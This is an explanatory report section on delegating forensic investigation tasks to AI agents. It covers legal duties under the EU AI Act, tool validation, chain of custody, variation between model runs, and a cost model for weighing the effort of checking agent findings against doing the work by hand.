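The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, and design it to log events automatically, be suitably accurate, and allow human oversight. Police forces that use the system have their own duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee it and keeping its logs. These duties start on December 2, 2027 at the earliest.

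The Act is less clear about agents that only search for relevant records. Finding a sign-in record may not count as evaluating its reliability, and the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. But an agent that ranks records by how trustworthy they seem also evaluates their reliability. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

National law, not the Act, determines whether a court can admit a finding. This category also doesn't cover Dana's firm when it investigates its own accounts for its own purposes. If the firm's report later became part of a prosecution, the court would still have to assess it, possibly without the documentation that a police system would need.

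### Validation on known data

Forensic laboratories have long had to show that their tools work. NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme specifies what each type of tool should do, tests tools on data with known contents and publishes the results. A test of a disk-copying program might check that the copy contains every sector of the original.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of mostly American practitioners, also advises laboratories to test tools on known data and document the results. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. It calls for validating the whole method, including the people who carry it out, against written requirements. Courts can take failure to follow the code into account.

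Validating an agent is harder than validating a disk copier, which does one job, because an agent chooses its own steps. The agent in Dana's case may start with sign-ins in one run and email in the next. To make the task manageable, a laboratory could validate one function at a time. For example, it could plant forwarding rules in 300 test mailboxes and count how many the agent finds and how many it reports that don't exist. The result would support only findings about forwarding rules.

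SWGDE's guidance on error mitigation explains why even ordinary tools don't always have a useful error rate. The chance that a modern hash algorithm gives two different files the same digest is tiny and can be calculated. But a bug in the program that computes the digest could give a wrong result whenever certain conditions occur. SWGDE calls such errors systematic and advises examiners to identify likely causes and control them, for instance by checking a result with a second tool.

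Agents make both kinds of error. An agent may misunderstand one column of a log in every run, and may also overlook a record in one run that it finds in the next. Repeated runs can reveal the overlooked record but not the misunderstood column, so a laboratory needs both an error rate and independent checks.

### Chain of custody

A chain of custody records who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. For Dana's laptop, it starts with the technician who collected the machine, then lists the disk image, its digest and each examiner who opened the image.

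The chain-of-custody record should include any work done by an agent. The examiner should note the model and its exact version, the harness, the instructions, the time of each run and the account under which it ran. If the model runs on another company's servers, the examiner should also note what data left the laboratory. Giving the agent a read-only copy of the evidence keeps most of its mistakes from damaging the chain of custody.

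Material from the web needs more care because it may disappear. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide from the University of California, Berkeley and the UN Human Rights Office, advises investigators to save the web address, the page's source code, a full capture of the page, any embedded media and the time of collection. It also advises them to compute a hash of what they saved.

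An agent that reads a forum post and reports its contents has done none of this. If the author deletes the post, the prosecution has only the agent's description. The harness should therefore save every page as the agent opens it, including pages the agent later judges irrelevant, because the defence may consider them relevant.

### Models that vary or disappear

Forensic examiners expect a method to be repeatable, meaning that the same person using the same tool on the same data gets the same result. They also value reproducibility, meaning that another examiner working independently reaches that result. A language model can fail the simpler test, repeatability, by giving the same person different results on the same data.

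In 2024, a New York court tested Microsoft Copilot in *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a family trust. An expert had used Copilot to check his calculations and couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge entered the same investment question on three court computers and got answers of about $949,071, $948,210 and a little over $951,000. They differed by only about 0.3%, but the arithmetic should have had one answer, and the court thought the variation was enough to call Copilot's reliability into question. It rejected the expert's valuation as unreliable and speculative. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the court also wanted special scrutiny of his use of AI.

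Variation between runs can be more damaging when the agent is searching for records. Suppose an agent reports the director's forwarding rule in 80% of runs, and the prosecution and defence each run it once. The chance that only one side's run includes the rule is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The rule is in the log either way, so anyone can settle the dispute by checking that entry. If the finding is that no other account was entered, and the two runs conflict, the court has no single entry it can check to decide between them.

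Developers can reduce this variation by turning off the random choices a model makes when generating text, although the output of a model on a provider's servers may still vary. Consistent answers can also be wrong, as Ding's repeated questions to GPT-4.1 showed.

Criminal trials often take place years after the investigation, so a provider may also have withdrawn the model by then. The defence could still read the agent's saved tool calls and rerun its queries on the log with ordinary software, but it could no longer measure how often that model missed forwarding rules or test whether a neutral instruction would have produced a different report.

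A laboratory can avoid this by using a downloadable model and keeping a copy of its files, the harness and the settings, as Hugging Face could have done with GLM 5.2. If it prefers a commercial model, it should run the validation tests while the model is still available and save every result. Tests of a newer model from the same company can't replace those results, because the newer model may get different things right and wrong.

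## When cheap checking justifies delegation

Validation tests measure how often an agent makes mistakes on a task. To decide whether to delegate the task, an investigator also needs to know how long a person takes to check the result, how many mistakes that person catches, and how much harm a missed mistake would do. In a February 2026 study, people spent nearly four minutes checking each answer from a web-browsing agent and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

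### Easy to check, or barely checked

"Low verification effort" can mean that a result is easy to check, or that the person responsible hardly checks it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. An agent's claim that a forwarding rule exists is also quick to check, by looking at the mailbox. A reviewer who skims a forty-page report and signs it also spends little time, but learns little about whether it is right.

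Time saved doesn't show whether an analyst checked an AI draft or simply accepted it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in place.

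Lijo then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 40 such drafts, 12 of which contained one planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the model looked up nearly every figure and missed no errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, it looked up an average of about two of each draft's nine figures and missed nine of the 12 errors. The model corrected every error whose source it opened, so the errors weren't hard to spot. Telling it to treat the 3% claim as unverified only reduced the number of missed errors from nine to seven.

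This experiment used an AI reviewer, so it doesn't measure how people behave. But people also tend to trust machines too readily, and a reviewer who believes an agent is nearly always right has a reason to stop opening records.

### A cost model

Symbols make the trade-off easier to see. Time and money are both measured in minutes of work, and a firm can convert money into minutes using an investigator's hourly pay.

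| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *H* | Time to do the task by hand |
| *h* | Share of results done by hand that are wrong |
| *q* | Share of the agent's results that are wrong |
| *V* | Time to check one of the agent's results |
| *s* | Share of the agent's wrong results that the check catches |
| *R* | Time to redo the task after the check catches an error |
| *L* | Loss from a wrong result that nobody catches |

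Delegation costs less than doing the work by hand when

*V* + *qsR* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* < *H* + *hL*.

The left side adds the checking time, the average time spent redoing caught errors, and the average loss from missed ones. The right side adds the time to do the work by hand and the average loss from the person's own mistakes.

The model assumes that every result is either right or wrong, every missed error does equal harm, redone work is always correct, and the check never rejects a correct result. It also assumes that nobody checks work done by hand, and that running, instructing and waiting for the agent takes no time, effort or money. Instructing it can take real effort, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this effort remains even if software can check the output perfectly. An investigator who spends ten minutes writing the instructions should add ten minutes to the left side.

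### The same five minutes with a good check and a poor one

Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to do a task and gets 5% of results wrong. The agent gets 10% wrong, a person spends five minutes checking each result, and redoing a wrong one takes 60 minutes.

| | By hand | Agent, check catches 90% | Agent, check catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing or checking the work | 60 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Redoing caught errors, on average | 0 | 5.4 min | 1.8 min |
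| Errors missed per 100 tasks | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Total cost | 60 + 0.05*L* | 10.4 + 0.01*L* | 6.8 + 0.07*L* |

With the 90% check, delegation takes less time and lets fewer errors through, so it is the better choice however large the loss from a missed error is. With the 30% check, it is better only while 6.8 + 0.07*L* is less than 60 + 0.05*L*, which is when a missed error loses less than 2,660 minutes, or about 44 hours of work. A wasted lead loses much less than that, but an intruder who keeps reading a firm's invoices could easily cause a larger loss.

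The poor check also looks more efficient, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors has less work to redo. It takes 6.8 minutes per task compared with 10.4, so a manager who tracks only time would favor it.

With these numbers, the check has to catch half of the agent's errors for delegation to be better no matter how large the loss from a missed error. In general, it has to catch a fraction 1 − *h*/*q* of them. An agent that makes fewer errors than a person meets this threshold without any check, though a check may still be worth the time. The check is worth the time when *V* is less than *qs*(*L* − *R*). For the five-minute check that catches 90% of errors, the loss from a missed error has to exceed about 116 minutes.

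The catch rate is hard to guess, and the few measurements of it are discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that an agent running GPT-5 had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant used both a standard record of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

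| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the third row follow from the study's published averages. The new display didn't help participants catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because they stopped rejecting correct answers, and they became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A catch rate of 54% would just pass the 50% threshold in the example above, but with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%.

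Lijo applied a similar calculation to an older experiment, in which consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so the help saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

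### Why "nothing found" is expensive to check

A positive finding is a claim that something exists or happened, and it usually refers to a specific record, as with the forwarding rule. Interpreting the record can take longer than opening it, but the reviewer knows where to look.

No single record can confirm a negative finding, such as "the intruder entered no other account", so the reviewer has to assess the whole search or repeat it. If checking one account's sign-ins, mail rules and devices takes ten minutes, checking the building firm's 38 accounts other than Dana's and the director's takes more than six hours.

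In the cost model, *V* then approaches *H*, and delegation saves almost no time. The agent may still be worth running alongside the person, though not as a replacement, because two searches can find what one misses.

One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues admitted to "trusting the model is doing this complete search" because they could check only whether particular facts were right, not whether the search was complete. In an earlier round, participants used an agent to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and such a list can be wrong even if every recipe on it is genuine. Five of ten attempts ended with a wrong list, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the section with the appetisers.

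Some negative findings are easy to check because a complete list of the relevant items exists. A script can print every forwarding rule in all forty mailboxes, and a person can read the output in a few minutes. The finding that no other mailbox forwards invoices is then nearly as easy to confirm as a positive one. No script can list every place where an intruder might have hidden something, so the claim that the intruder has gone is still hard to confirm. An investigator can often save a lot of work by replacing a broad negative claim with several narrow ones that software can test.

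### Five tasks, from a query to an accusation

| Task | A sufficient check | Cost of a missed error | What to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a log query | Run it on an event known to be in the log | Usually a few wasted minutes | The whole task |
| Finding a forwarding rule | Open the mailbox settings | A false lead | The whole search |
| Closing an alert as harmless | Confirm the harmless explanation | An attack continues unnoticed | Alerts with an explanation someone can confirm |
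| Clearing a suspect machine | Search the machine again by other means | The intruder keeps access | A first search, but not the decision |
| Naming a person | Verify every link and look for contradictions | An innocent person is accused | A list of candidates |

The investigator can test the query for foreign sign-ins in a minute by checking that it returns one they already know about, the 02:14 sign-in to Dana's account. If that row is missing, the query is wrong. A query that returns it could still miss others, so this test isn't enough if the investigator plans to rely on an empty result.

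Closing an alert means concluding that nothing malicious happened, and the agent can sometimes support that conclusion with a specific fact. If it reports that Dana is on holiday in the country where the sign-in came from, a reviewer can confirm that with her manager. If it reports only that nothing looked suspicious, the reviewer would have to repeat the search to check this, so it is safer to send the alert to an analyst.

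Wiping a suspect machine and reinstalling its software may take less time overall than checking it. Suppose a search takes 60 minutes and wrongly clears the machine 5% of the time, while wiping and reinstalling takes 180 minutes and reliably removes the intruder. Reinstalling then takes less time on average if a missed intruder would take more than 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, to deal with. The firm should keep a disk image as evidence, but it no longer has to prove that the old system was clean.

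Naming a person is a positive finding, but it still takes a lot of work to check, because every link between the name Peter Novak and a particular man must be checked separately. Most of the loss from a mistake falls on that man, so a firm that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low and check too little.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list verifiability and reversibility among the properties that should decide how to delegate a task. The investigator can rewrite a bad query, but can't fully undo an accusation after Novak's employer has heard it. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that closely monitoring an agent on high-stakes work can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

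### Checking a random sample

If a team has too many results to check them all, it can check a random sample. As with validation tests, if *n* checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication.

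Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks without an error, or 25 hours at five minutes each. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

The rule also assumes that the checker catches every error. If it catches only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). At the 54% catch rate from the web-browsing study, the limit on the error rate after 300 results with no detected errors rises to about 1.9%.

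The sample has to be random. Checking results that look odd is useful and may find more errors, but reviewers can't use those results to calculate the agent's overall error rate. The sample must also come from the kind of work the agent will keep doing, and, as with validation tests, the error rate applies only to the same model and instructions.

A team doesn't always need to show an error rate below 1% before it stops fully checking drafts. In Lijo's experiment, a full check of a brief took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted 600, so checking saved time only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. About 67 drafts without an error would have been enough to justify stopping the checks. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which put its error rate below 2.1%.

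Random samples work badly when the errors that matter are rare. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, and closes 9,000 as harmless, including four of the attacks. A random sample of 300 closed alerts has only about a 13% chance of containing at least one of those four. The team will usually see a clean sample and conclude, correctly, that fewer than 1% of closed alerts are attacks, without learning that the agent missed 40% of the attacks.

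### Planting known cases

The team can measure recall by adding cases whose answers it already knows. It might stage 20 attacks, mix their alerts into the ordinary queue and count how many of the attacks the agent escalates. An agent that misses 40% of such attacks would almost never catch all 20, so this test would expose a weakness that the 300 random checks would probably miss.

Twenty cases still give only a rough estimate of recall. If the agent finds 18 of them, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%.

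Supervisors can also use planted cases to measure the reviewer. If a supervisor adds 20 false findings to agents' reports and the reviewer catches 11, the estimate of *s* is 55%. Without such a test, a firm has little basis for putting any number into the cost model. The supervisor must keep a list of the false findings and remove them before anyone acts on a report. Test material should be planted only in copies or staged systems, never in original evidence.

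The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, as Lijo warns about the review experiment. When the model in that experiment could look up some or all of the figures, it caught 89% of those copied from the wrong company but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error, across the different lookup limits. A wrong company's figure appears twice in the same brief, which makes the error easier to spot. A team that planted only obvious attacks would get a similarly inflated result, and no team can plant a trick it hasn't thought of. It therefore helps to add past incidents that the agent has never seen.

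### Will checking become the main constraint?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that agents will produce more work than people can verify, because computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate while checking still depends on human time and experience. They expect reviewers to move from full audits to sampling. They also worry that automating junior work will remove the practice through which people become good reviewers. Their claims come from an economic model rather than measurement, but they fit forensic work well, since examiners learn what a normal log looks like by reading many of them.

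Checking can greatly limit the time saved by delegation. According to Lijo, in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced the draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. OpenAI's paper estimated a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times, because experts had to redo failed drafts. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of about 100 times, which counts only the model's own time.

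Yuvaraj (2025) goes further in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, arguing that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible because their duty not to mislead the court means every gain in efficiency brings a matching need to check by hand. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that the argument lacks fresh empirical evidence and that lawyers can use AI for selected parts of a case. The objection is fair. In the cost model, Yuvaraj's claim holds for tasks where *V* is close to *H*, such as confirming that no relevant case exists. But if finding a useful case takes an hour and reading it takes ten minutes, the lawyer saves time even with a complete check.

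Software engineers seem to choose which tasks to delegate roughly by how easily they can check the results. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to its model Claude. One called Claude excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Those answers describe the models of mid-2025, and the share of work that can be fully delegated is probably higher now.

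People can also mistake a finding that is quick to read for one that is easy to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. Similarly, a manager can read "the event log shows no remote access" in seconds, but only someone who knows which events record remote access can check it.

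The person who decides how much to check may not bear the full loss from a missed error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs effort against personal loss, while the institution bears a larger one. With the 30% check from the worked example, if a missed error sets the investigator back 500 minutes and the firm 5,000, the investigator gains by delegating because 500 is below the limit of 2,660, but the firm loses because 5,000 is above it. This can happen even when the investigator is diligent and judges the agent correctly. Huang and colleagues also find that a better model can make matters worse, because people who are poor at checking may delegate more.

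Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician who read 38 sets of medical images. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis on every condition in 17 cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone did so in 14. The two-case drop may well be chance, but the pattern fits someone who checked too little. The model estimates the clinician's catch rate at only 9%.

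### Automating or speeding up the check

Human time matters less if software can do the checking. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. This is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the model misses, because developers can't react to comments it never made. The same model also writes code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

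*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) measured how well ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. The agents attempted a check over 99% of the time, and when a check flagged an error, the error was real in about 93% of cases. But many wrong solutions passed the checks, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected. A flagged error is therefore worth acting on, but passing a self-check is only weak evidence that the work is correct. Because the repair rate is so low, the cost model's assumption that redone work is correct fails unless a person redoes it.

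Code is easier to check than most investigations because a developer can run it and see whether it works. Software can similarly check a positive finding against the record it cites, but an omission has no cited record to check. Automation will therefore probably make positive findings easier to check long before it helps much with negative ones.

Better tools can also reduce the time people spend checking. In *HANSEL* (2026), people checking a web agent's answers needed less time and effort when they could explore the evidence interactively. The time comparison covers only the trials in which they reached the right answer, so it shows that they checked faster, not that they caught more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results are a reason to measure both speed and the share of errors caught.

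Checking an agent's work along the way can take less time than waiting until the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared the two approaches on tasks of 8 to 16 steps and found that intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5% on average. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. An early check could help in an investigation because each step depends on the ones before it. A person who spends two minutes reading the first few queries could notice that the agent has searched only Dana's account, and widen the search before the agent writes its report.
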